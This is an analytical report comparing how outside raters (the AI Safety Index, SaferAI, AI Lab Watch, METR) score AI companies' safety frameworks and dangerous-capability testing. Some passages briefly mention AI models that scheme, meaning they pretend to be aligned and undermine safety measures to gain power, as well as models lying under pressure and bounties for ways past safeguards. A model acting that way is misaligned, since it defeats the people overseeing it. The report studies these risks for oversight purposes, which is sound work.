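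A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous or closely related task with and without help from an AI model. No company reported one for its flagship model in this edition, and a reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector". However, Anthropic had run two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one under review. An outside laboratory had also run a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. A study that counted trials over several model generations would find differences between companies that this edition's indicator misses.

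Independent review means that outside experts check a company's own evaluations, including whether the reported results are accurate and whether the conclusions follow. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". This may change because an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The audits will check whether a developer complies with the law, including its obligations about its framework, which is a narrower question than whether its tests are good.

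External testing before release is more common. It means that outsiders run their own tests on a model, and four companies reported some:

- Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.7 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for tests of hacking ability and misalignment.
- OpenAI used the widest range of testers the reviewers saw, including the British and American government institutes, Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking.
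- Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its testers.
- Meta named eight organisations, although some of them helped to design tests or interpret results.

Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no external testing, and the sheet has no details for the other four.

The reviewers had doubts about how independent this testing was. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay testers, though both say that payment never depends on the results. Both also have the final say over what their model cards include about the findings. At both companies, the longest access any tester had was between two and three weeks.

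Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably gets past its safeguards on biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for something similar with GPT-5.5. Google's programme covers a wide range of AI flaws and abuse. The sheet describes Meta's programme as restricted to privacy and security issues, but the Institute says in its summary of Meta's progress that the bounties cover catastrophic risks. xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour and AI safety, and the remaining four companies have no public programme.

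### Safety Frameworks and Current Harms

The Safety Frameworks domain is closest in subject to SaferAI's ratings and uses the same four dimensions, but the Institute's panel does the grading. The panel sticks to frameworks less strictly than SaferAI does, so a low passing grade doesn't show that a company has one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but each got a D-, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing voluntary commitments. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, one step higher.

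Current Harms is meant to cover demonstrated outcomes. Four of its nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests or lies under pressure. The other five cover protection against people removing a model's safeguards through further training, watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, major incidents, and military use.

The benchmarks alone would rank the companies very differently. Google DeepMind's and xAI's models have the same average on three of the four sets, and xAI's does better on the fourth. Google DeepMind nevertheless got a C and xAI an F. The reviewers criticised xAI mainly because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Such incidents are good evidence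 of harm, but weak evidence of whether a company tested for biological weapons risks.

Some of the benchmark figures also call for caution. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 for accuracy on a test of social bias. Scoring requires an exact match, so the zero may reflect the format of the model's answers. Its average of 0.87 for that set of tests excludes the zero and would otherwise be 0.70. Other companies' averages include their scores on the same test, even Mistral's 0.14. Meta's Muse Spark has no results on any of the four sets, so its D- in this domain must come entirely from the other evidence.

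The Institute advises treating benchmark performance as a minimum. It acknowledges that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate harm, because many harms, such as the erosion of users' cognitive independence and effects on education systems, are hard to measure or attribute to one company.

### The limits of what companies disclose

The Institute warns more broadly that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. It also can't verify companies' claims. Alibaba Cloud's F for Risk Assessment, for example, could mean that the company did no testing or that it tested thoroughly but never published the results. The Institute also says that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue a good safety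 culture.

Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI said in the survey that external tests of its model finished after many of its own staff had started using it, and the Institute criticises that delay in its report. Meta said its external tests came before internal use, so the report is wrong to describe OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify when their tests took place, so the reviewers had no comparable delay to criticise.

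## AI Lab Watch and METR's common elements: a checklist of wanted actions and a record of shared clauses

A panel makes the judgments for the AI Safety Index, but one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, chose AI Lab Watch's criteria, set the weights and gave the scores. He listed actions that he thinks AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks, collected public information on what each company was doing, and scored how well those actions matched his list. A company can earn points for research or tests that its framework never mentions, as in the Index, and can lose points for not doing things it never promised to do.

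### A forerunner in 2023

Stein-Perlman had helped score companies before he launched his site. On 27 October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published 42 practices it wanted frontier AI companies to follow. At its request, six companies published their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15 researchers that included Stein-Perlman, compared the policies with the practices. A policy got two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing, so the maximum was 84.

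Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. OpenAI was about one point out of 84 behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Some of the lost points reflected the documents more than the companies' conduct. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, where it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. Microsoft lost points for referring readers to a policy that OpenAI hadn't finished. Meta did badly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which the reviewers linked to the debate over whether companies should release their models openly. The same debate came up when Stein-Perlman published his own scorecard.

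### The 2024 scorecard and open release

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) announced the project's first version on 30 April 2024. It was unfunded and not affiliated with any organisation. One group of criteria covered deployment. A company was supposed to keep its most powerful models private or offer them through an API, which lets customers use a model without getting its weights. Failing that, it should at least name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights.

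A critic on one of the forums where he announced the site objected that this penalised open release, which wasn't clearly harmful at the time. The critic pointed out that Meta already held back some image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was weighing costs and benefits. Another reader disagreed at first but changed their mind after looking at the criteria more closely. A company with an excellent risk policy could satisfy the first criterion and still lose points on the others, because they required particular countermeasures whatever the company concluded under its policy.

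Stein-Perlman agreed that this part of the scorecard was flawed, though he doubted that more careful wording would change any company's score. Still, a study using the 2024 deployment scores would partly measure which companies release their weights.

On another forum, he wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that a version of the project designed to get attention would have better-justified criteria with less focus on existential risk, the backing of a credible organisation, and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected somebody else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its Index later that year.

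### The 2025 rebuild

Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he explains that he redid the content from scratch, so the two versions don't form a series. The new one has seven categories:

- **Risk assessment:** running dangerous capability evaluations and uplift experiments, and preparing to check how models will behave when the stakes are high.
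- **Scheming risk prevention:** preparing for models that pretend to be aligned and undermine safety measures in order to gain power.
- **Boosting safety research:** doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and helping outside researchers.
- **Misuse prevention:** preparing to stop catastrophic misuse of models offered through an API.
- **Preparation for extreme security:** getting ready to protect weights and code from even the most capable state attackers.
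- **Risk information sharing:** telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- **Planning:** having a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

The table shows how AI Lab Watch scored seven companies as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
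| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
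| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Each category adds its score multiplied by its weight to a company's total. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment adds 11.9 points to its total, and its 68% for boosting safety research adds 9.5. The other five categories together add only about six points. Research accounts for 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points (before rounding). xAI and Microsoft both have 3% overall, but xAI got most of its points for sharing information and Microsoft for research.

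A researcher interested in testing should therefore look at the risk assessment row instead of the total. In that row, OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, and four other companies score 0% or 1%. An influence study based on this row would have three companies with meaningful scores and four with scores near zero.

The objection about open release is weaker against the new version. A company that releases its model weights may still find it hard to earn points for misuse prevention or security, which together make up 24% of the overall score. But no company scores well in these categories. Anthropic gets the most from the two combined, at just 1.8 points.

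The choice of criteria matters far more. Microsoft tied for second place in the 2023 review with 75% but has 3% on AI Lab Watch, although Stein-Perlman worked on both assessments. The 2023 review compared a policy document with a broad government list, while AI Lab Watch compares a company's actions with one researcher's list for extreme risks. Microsoft could therefore have received both scores without changing anything between the two dates.

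### Stein-Perlman's doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman says on the site that he endorses the words more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights "are largely judgment calls". Each weight reflects both how important a category currently is for safety and how much its criteria reveal about a company. A low weight can therefore mean that a subject is unimportant or that outsiders can't see much of it.

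When he announced the rebuild, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader asked why it had so many numbers, and he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any available substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

Anthropic's 27% is hard to interpret. The criteria have different weights, so it isn't the share of wanted actions that the company takes, and it certainly doesn't mean that its models are 27% safe. One of the site's designers defended the numbers as a way to find the interesting parts, such as rows where companies differ a lot. A study could use them the same way, then work from the evidence under each cell.

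Stein-Perlman stopped updating the scorecard in September 2025, so it doesn't cover models and policies that companies have released since. He had started a separate site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' dangerous capability evaluations. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he called the site "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals" that he knew of. That site is more relevant than the scorecard to a study of testing.

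### METR's nine elements

METR doesn't give percentages, so it avoids the problem of what they mean. It lists which of the twelve published frameworks contain each of nine elements and quotes passages from the frameworks. The table gives the results for December 2025.

| Element | What the framework has to include | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new protections | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
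| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access or on the model itself, to prevent dangerous use | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment for development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
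| Capability elicitation | An intention to test in ways that don't underestimate the model | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Evaluation frequency | When and how often the company will run evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 | None |
| Update policy | An intention to revise the policy periodically | 12 | None |

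As of November 2026, the 9 December 2025 edition is still the latest on METR's list of publications.

The nine elements come from the first edition, in August 2024, which described what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. Those three companies therefore started with all nine. METR then checked nine newer frameworks for the same elements. If NVIDIA or Cohere had included a valuable clause that none of the first three had, the table would have no row for it. A framework with many elements resembles the three early ones, and whether it is good depends on how good they were.

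METR doesn't present the table as a ranking. It also warns readers of *Published company policies*, its index of the policy documents, not to take a listing as an endorsement of a policy's substance.

### Counting the elements, and the ceiling effect

Readers can still easily turn the table into a score by counting each company's elements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon has eight and Magic has seven. xAI has six because it lacks elicitation, evaluation frequency and conditions for halting development. Naver and NVIDIA have five each, and Cohere has four.

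Half of the companies are therefore at the maximum. This is a ceiling effect, in which so many subjects reach the highest possible score that the measure can't distinguish between them. Anthropic and Microsoft get the same count, although Stelling and colleagues score Anthropic's framework at 34% and Microsoft's at 18%.

The element count is the same for all six companies at the ceiling, so it can't replace SaferAI's 65 criteria for comparing them. The six include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the companies an influence study would most want to compare. Rank correlation, which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely two ratings put the same companies in the same order, doesn't reveal this limitation. Across all twelve companies, the correlation between the count and SaferAI's overall scores is about 0.89, because the count separates the top six from the other six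 and roughly orders those below the ceiling. No correlation can be calculated within the top six, since their counts don't vary.

The ceiling is low because an element can be present in very different forms. For example, METR lists the frameworks of Microsoft, Magic and xAI as all having capability thresholds. Microsoft's framework sorts models into four risk levels by how much they help people with different amounts of expertise. Magic's has "high-level, illustrative capability levels" and a promise to develop detailed evaluations later. xAI's describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

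Frameworks can also change a lot without any change in the count. In METR's March 2025 edition, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion and Google DeepMind's did not. By the December edition, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. Both frameworks had nine elements in both editions.

*Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document the company publishes for California's law. The changelog lists revisions to risk tiers or thresholds in March, June and July 2026. A table like METR's would likewise have listed thresholds as present throughout, whether the revisions made them stricter or looser.

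### Which questions a record of clauses can answer

Presence data suits a study of whether a clause spread. Since the elements come from three early frameworks, a researcher can look at how many of the nine later ones adopted each:

| Element | Later frameworks with it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations, accountability, update policy | 9 each |
| Model weight security | 8 |
| Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, evaluation frequency | 6 each |
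| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Capability elicitation | 4 |

Companies were least likely to adopt clauses about stopping development and about testing thoroughly enough to find what a model can do. Cohere is the only company with no condition for halting either development or deployment.

Other organisations have described frameworks without scoring them, and their work helps in deciding which clauses to track. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum, an industry body, describes the list as a preliminary consensus among its member firms. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, groups current practices into three areas: risk identification and assessment, mitigation, and governance.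 Both are guides to writing a framework, while METR's table records what companies wrote.

The overlap between the lists makes it less likely that METR's elements reflect only METR's preferences, but the lists aren't fully independent because the Forum cites METR's analysis for examples. The Forum's table of components also has no entry for elicitation, so a study that took its clauses from that table could omit the element most closely related to the quality of testing.

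METR's two 2025 editions also allow a small before-and-after comparison. Between March and December, the table gained six entries and lost one. NVIDIA gained entries for conditions for halting development and an accountability process, Cohere gained one for deployment mitigations, and Meta gained one for evaluation frequency. xAI, which had replaced a draft with a final framework, gained two entries and lost one. A new entry could come from METR reading the same text differently, so a researcher should compare the two versions of a framework before treating the entry as a new clause.

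Even if a clause really did spread among companies, that doesn't show who caused it to spread. The Seoul commitments, California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for thresholds, so a company could have added thresholds without anyone from the safety community persuading it.

A clause also doesn't show that the company keeps its promise. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include security for model weights, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies showed the least commitment to weight security.

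Presence data is least suited to showing whether testing improved. Magic could raise its count from seven to eight by adding a sentence about elicitation to its policy, without running any new tests. Microsoft's count would stay at nine even if its testers spent twice as long on each model.

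## Whether the scores record testing or documents

Measures other than METR's count can also change while a company's testing stays the same. Comparing how each instrument would rate hypothetical companies that differ in only one respect can show how far that instrument depends on documents.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose companies A and B run identical tests for biological weapons risks and publish full reports on them, but A's framework is long and specific while B's is two vague pages.

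SaferAI would score company B far below company A, and METR would list fewer elements for company B. In the AI Safety Index, company B would lose marks mainly in the Safety Frameworks domain. If company A got a B- there and company B got a D-, their overall scores would differ by about 0.33 (2.0 ÷ 6). AI Lab Watch would hardly distinguish the two companies, since its criteria are mostly about other actions.

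Now suppose B copies A's framework but keeps its test results private. SaferAI and METR would rate the two companies the same, while the Index and AI Lab Watch would rate B lower on risk assessment, even though the tests are still identical. A drop from a C+ to an F in risk assessment would lower B's Index score by about 0.38 points. On AI Lab Watch, a company with Anthropic's marks for risk assessment could lose up to 11.9 of its 27 points.

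The second experiment keeps the documents the same and changes the tests. Companies C and D have the same framework, and both report that experts probed the model with tools and repeated attempts. C's experts worked for two months, while D's worked for an afternoon. Unless the reports or an outside tester revealed the difference, the companies would get the same ratings on all four instruments.

| Difference between the companies | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | METR's elements |
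|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tests and test reports, weaker framework | Lower | Lower in one domain | Little change | Fewer |
| Same tests and framework, no test reports | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Same published documents, weaker tests | Same | Same | Same | Same |

D could even score higher than C. Weak tests detect fewer dangerous abilities, so D might sincerely report that its model is below every threshold, while C reports that its model has crossed one. An Index reviewer could then mark C down for a problem that only C's better tests revealed.

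### Amazon, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5

Amazon has SaferAI's highest score for security measures, at 74%. Microsoft has 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI have 40% each, and Meta has 10%. Stelling and colleagues attribute Amazon's score to nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, where Amazon names an encryption standard and a certified service for managing encryption keys. Amazon also describes how it decides whether its measures are sufficient.

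Some of this detail is good evidence of practice. Outsiders can check a named certification, and a company that sells cloud computing probably uses the security products it describes. But the score doesn't show that Amazon protects its model weights better than Anthropic does, because Anthropic might have similar protections and prefer not to describe them. The score also isn't evidence about dangerous capability evaluations. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, noted that Amazon said it had done a little red-teaming of its Nova models but hadn't shared the results.

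xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite its commitment to share results. This is the clearest case of a company not doing what it promised. SaferAI scores only commitments, so it still gave xAI 75% for promising to publish risk assessments regularly, the same score as OpenAI.

The case is slightly complicated because xAI had published only a draft framework when it launched Grok 4. The final version followed in August and dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's abilities on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

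xAI did report results later. The Future of Life Institute cites a model card for Grok 4.1, dated 17 November 2025, that compares the model's biological knowledge with Grok 4's. xAI had therefore tested Grok 4 by then, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it did so before the launch. An influence study would want to know exactly that, because tests that a company runs after a launch can't have affected the decision to launch.

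Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation, making an experimental version public in March 2025 and publishing the first model card in April. The delay didn't violate Google DeepMind's framework, which doesn't commit it to publishing evaluation results. However, Google had agreed with the White House in 2023 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and safety.

A rater who collected evidence that summer and found a model card would not see the delay, but could more easily judge the quality of the report. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Stein-Perlman found that Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests. The company's later report on Gemini 3 Pro covers much more, including open-ended questions, expert red-teaming compared against what people could find on the web, and early results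 from an outside laboratory trial. Google DeepMind may be testing more than it did in 2025 or reporting more of the testing it does, and a higher score for risk assessment would be consistent with either.

### Do companies disclose what they do?

These cases don't rule out using documents as a proxy for testing. A researcher could argue that companies usually disclose what they do, that their commitments bind them, and that a detailed document takes real effort to produce. If all of that were true, better documents would generally mean better testing.

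The claim about disclosure has some merit. A company that has paid for good tests has a reason to publicise them, and the leading developers now publish a lot. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, for instance, compares the model with 19 PhD scientists on questions about laboratory protocols. California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they deploy a new frontier model. A launch with no safety documentation, like Grok 4's, would now be legally risky.

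The number of safety frameworks is a poor guide to openness in general, because companies can publish more of them while becoming less transparent in other ways. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. In the same year, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate rating of how much developers disclose, was 40 out of 100, and a weighted average for the main developers had fallen by nine points in a year. That index also covers subjects such as training data, so the fall doesn't show that companies published less about dangerous capability tests.

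Vishwarupe and colleagues also write that when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the testers' procedure or its reasons for choosing the threshold. Their example of relatively good disclosure is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important sections, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

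Other reviews of test reports found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on chemical and biological tests against the STREAM reporting standard, and recommended more transparency where reporting is still limited.

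Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. But a study can't easily ignore the missing information, because the companies with the most alarming results may have the most to withhold. A short report could therefore reflect either careless testing or careful testing whose details were left out.

The Future of Life Institute also recognised in its summer 2025 edition that better disclosure alone can improve a score. It suggested improvements companies could make "with relatively modest effort", such as explaining their risk assessment methods more openly. A higher grade may therefore not reflect any new tests.

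### Do commitments bind?

The best evidence that commitments bind companies comes from the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. Companies also word many clauses so loosely that they would be hard to violate, and they can revise the others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause, and the Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

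Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, protecting model weights, watermarking and public reporting. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers didn't use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

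The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed last, had the lowest at 13.3%.

These scores are closer to measuring conduct than SaferAI's because a promise alone doesn't earn a point, but they count only conduct that was disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept most of the others and still scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, for example, that a company might have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects model weights.

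The abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, but the results section and the table of scores give 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has 100% in the table, although the text lists it among eleven companies with 0% and states that no company got full marks. Counting Palantir as zero produces the 17%. Both averages are low, and either could reflect secrecy as much as weak security.

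Amazon met one of the three indicators for weight security, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each met two. SaferAI, however, puts Amazon ahead of those three companies. The two assessments used different criteria and evidence from different dates, so they don't contradict each other, but a study's conclusion about security could depend on which one it used.

The overall score also has little to do with testing. Only three of the 30 indicators are about red-teaming: whether a company does it internally, whether it involves outsiders, and whether it covers all the risks in the commitment. Seven companies had evidence of internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of covering every risk. Another indicator is whether a company reported safety evaluations, and five did. Four others are about watermarking. Fourteen companies got full marks on those, many because they didn't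 make models that generate images or sound. An influence study would do better to use the red-teaming indicators separately.

Two of the researchers independently coded all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Publishing the initial agreement is an advantage over SaferAI and the Index, but the coders would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance if each awarded a point about 53% of the time, as in the final scores. Corrected for chance, their agreement would be about 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, which would make scoring harder for any rater.

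### Does detail reflect effort?

A company would struggle to write a good account of elicitation without staff who understood it, and a company with such staff is more likely to test well. In the 2026 Index, the five companies with a published framework were also the only ones to report dangerous capability evaluations as part of a risk assessment.

The connection is weaker among companies that have frameworks. SaferAI found a detailed risk model in xAI's framework, but the Index's reviewers gave xAI a D- for Risk Assessment. The two assessments used evidence from different dates, so the framework may have changed in between.

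Stein-Perlman's AI Safety Claims project allows a closer comparison because it covers the companies' test reports. He announced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* and summarised its findings in June 2025. He mainly examined whether the reported results supported the companies' conclusions that their models weren't too dangerous, and judged that for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic they mostly didn't.

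OpenAI, for example, reported four biological tests of its o3 model. It wrote that the first was close to the point where it could no longer measure improvement, and that o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but hadn't reached that point. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained how it got from the results to the conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind. He had a similar complaint about Anthropic, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the company's threshold for biological weapons without making clear which tests had determined that conclusion.

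He also found signs of poor elicitation. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although in practice a user can often try several times and keep the best result. Google DeepMind at first also counted only one attempt on its only test of this kind, and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

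In another case, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks where METR had got 0.51. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference. Still, SaferAI gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks high marks for what they contain on elicitation, and those marks would not have led a reader to expect the problems he found.

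His project is also limited because one person did the analysis, and he says he cherry-picked his elicitation examples because companies publish too little for a systematic review. Companies' claims also changed soon afterwards. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety therefore depended on their safeguards and security, and he thought xAI had barely described its filters.

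Some reports have since improved. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 compares the model with numerical thresholds the company set in advance for some of the abilities most relevant to its Critical level. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI never said what would change its mind. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the newer reports.

Even a thorough test may have little effect on a decision. Stein-Perlman doubted that companies' results changed their safeguards or releases much in practice. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 partly supports this doubt. The company concluded that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, based on the pace of improvement across its models and the judgment of the officer responsible for its framework. It also ran tests on research tasks but didn't base the conclusion on them. In biology,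 however, Anthropic applied stronger protections because its tests couldn't rule out that a model would give dangerous help. A study that only counted tests would treat these two cases the same.

### Correlations between the Index's domains

The Index grades frameworks and risk assessments separately, which allows a rough test of whether companies that score well on documents also score well on testing. Each domain's letter grades rank the nine companies, with tied companies sharing the average of their places. The table shows the rank correlation between the Safety Frameworks domain and each other domain in the Summer 2026 edition.

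| Domain compared with Safety Frameworks | All nine companies | The six below the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Existential Safety | 0.84 | None, as all six got an F |
| Current Harms | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The 0.95 correlation for Risk Assessment gives less support for using frameworks as a proxy than its size suggests, because most of the Risk Assessment grades are ties, with three companies on C+ and four on F. The correlation shows that the same companies are at the top, in the middle and at the bottom in both domains, but it can't be used to identify differences in testing among the top three.

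Companies with good frameworks may actually test more. It would be surprising if they differed from the others only in what they report. xAI and Meta, for example, could hardly have published detailed results without running tests.

Both grades could also depend on disclosure. This would explain why framework grades correlate even more strongly with Information Sharing, which is largely about openness. The Institute's explanation of the Risk Assessment grades supports this reading. It places Google DeepMind slightly behind because of "the granularity of its model-card reporting". Framework grades have the lowest correlation with Current Harms, where much of the evidence comes from benchmarks and news reports that companies don't control.

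Another explanation for the low correlation with Current Harms is that much of that domain has little to do with dangerous capability testing. The correlation of 0.06 also changes a lot when a single company is left out, rising to 0.47 without xAI and falling to −0.38 without Mistral. With so few companies, the result is consistent with anything from a moderate negative to a moderate positive relationship.

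A third possibility is that reviewers carry their impressions of a company from one domain to another. Someone impressed by Anthropic's framework might read its test reports more generously. The correlation of 0.90 with Governance, a domain about legal structure and whistleblowing, fits this explanation, but it also fits a general difference in how seriously companies take safety. Reviewers do vary a company's grades between domains, since they gave Z.ai a C- for Current Harms and an F for Risk Assessment. The Institute could test for this carryover by comparing domains that the same person graded with domains that different people graded, but outsiders can't because the individual grades are confidential.

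Comparing different raters avoids the problem of a shared panel. Six companies have both an overall SaferAI score and an AI Lab Watch score for risk assessment, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.8. Impressions that reviewers carried between the Index's domains can't explain that agreement, but differences in how much companies disclose still could, because Stein-Perlman also had to rely on public information.

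The choice between these explanations matters less if a study keeps different kinds of evidence apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting a model's capabilities, its behaviour in safety tests and its developer's disclosures separately rather than as one safety score. A study that uses the Index can partly follow this advice by analysing Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Current Harms as three outcomes. The overall score would not show whether companies close to the safety community lead only on frameworks.

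## Whether the raters' community origins bias comparisons

Splitting the Index into domains wouldn't help an influence study if raters from the safety community treated companies close to them differently in every domain. The researcher would find a gap between strongly and weakly tied companies in each one, and could mistake the raters' attitudes for the community's influence on the companies.

### What counts as rater bias

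Imagine two companies whose safety practice is equally good and equally well documented. One has strong ties to the community and the other has weak ones. Rater bias is any difference between the scores they could expect that comes from the rater or the criteria:

rater bias = expected score with strong ties − expected score with weak ties, for equal practice and equal documentation

A positive number means the rating favours companies close to the community, and a negative number means it is harder on them. Being equally strict with every company doesn't count as bias.

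A true difference in practice isn't bias, even if the rater is friendly with the company that scores higher. If Anthropic runs more evaluations for dangerous capabilities than Mistral and gets a better grade for it, the grade is right whoever gave it. But if a Chinese company publishes its test results only in Chinese and the rater misses them, its low score is due to rater bias. If the company publishes nothing in any language, the low score is due to the lack of documents.

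A researcher can't separate bias from influence using the scores alone, because both could make companies close to the community score higher. The researcher has to look at what the raters ask for, who they are, who pays them, what they can see, and how they judge unclear evidence.

### Criteria that the community wrote

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so its table partly measures how far companies have adopted METR's own idea. A company that manages risk in another way gets no credit. NVIDIA's framework, for example, sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR doesn't list it as having capability thresholds, but SaferAI gave it 75% for tracking risks, the joint highest mark.

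METR also helps companies write these documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice and secondarily on METR's common elements, so a company that uses it would probably include several of those elements. But METR put the template in the public domain, which reduces the advantage of personal ties to METR.

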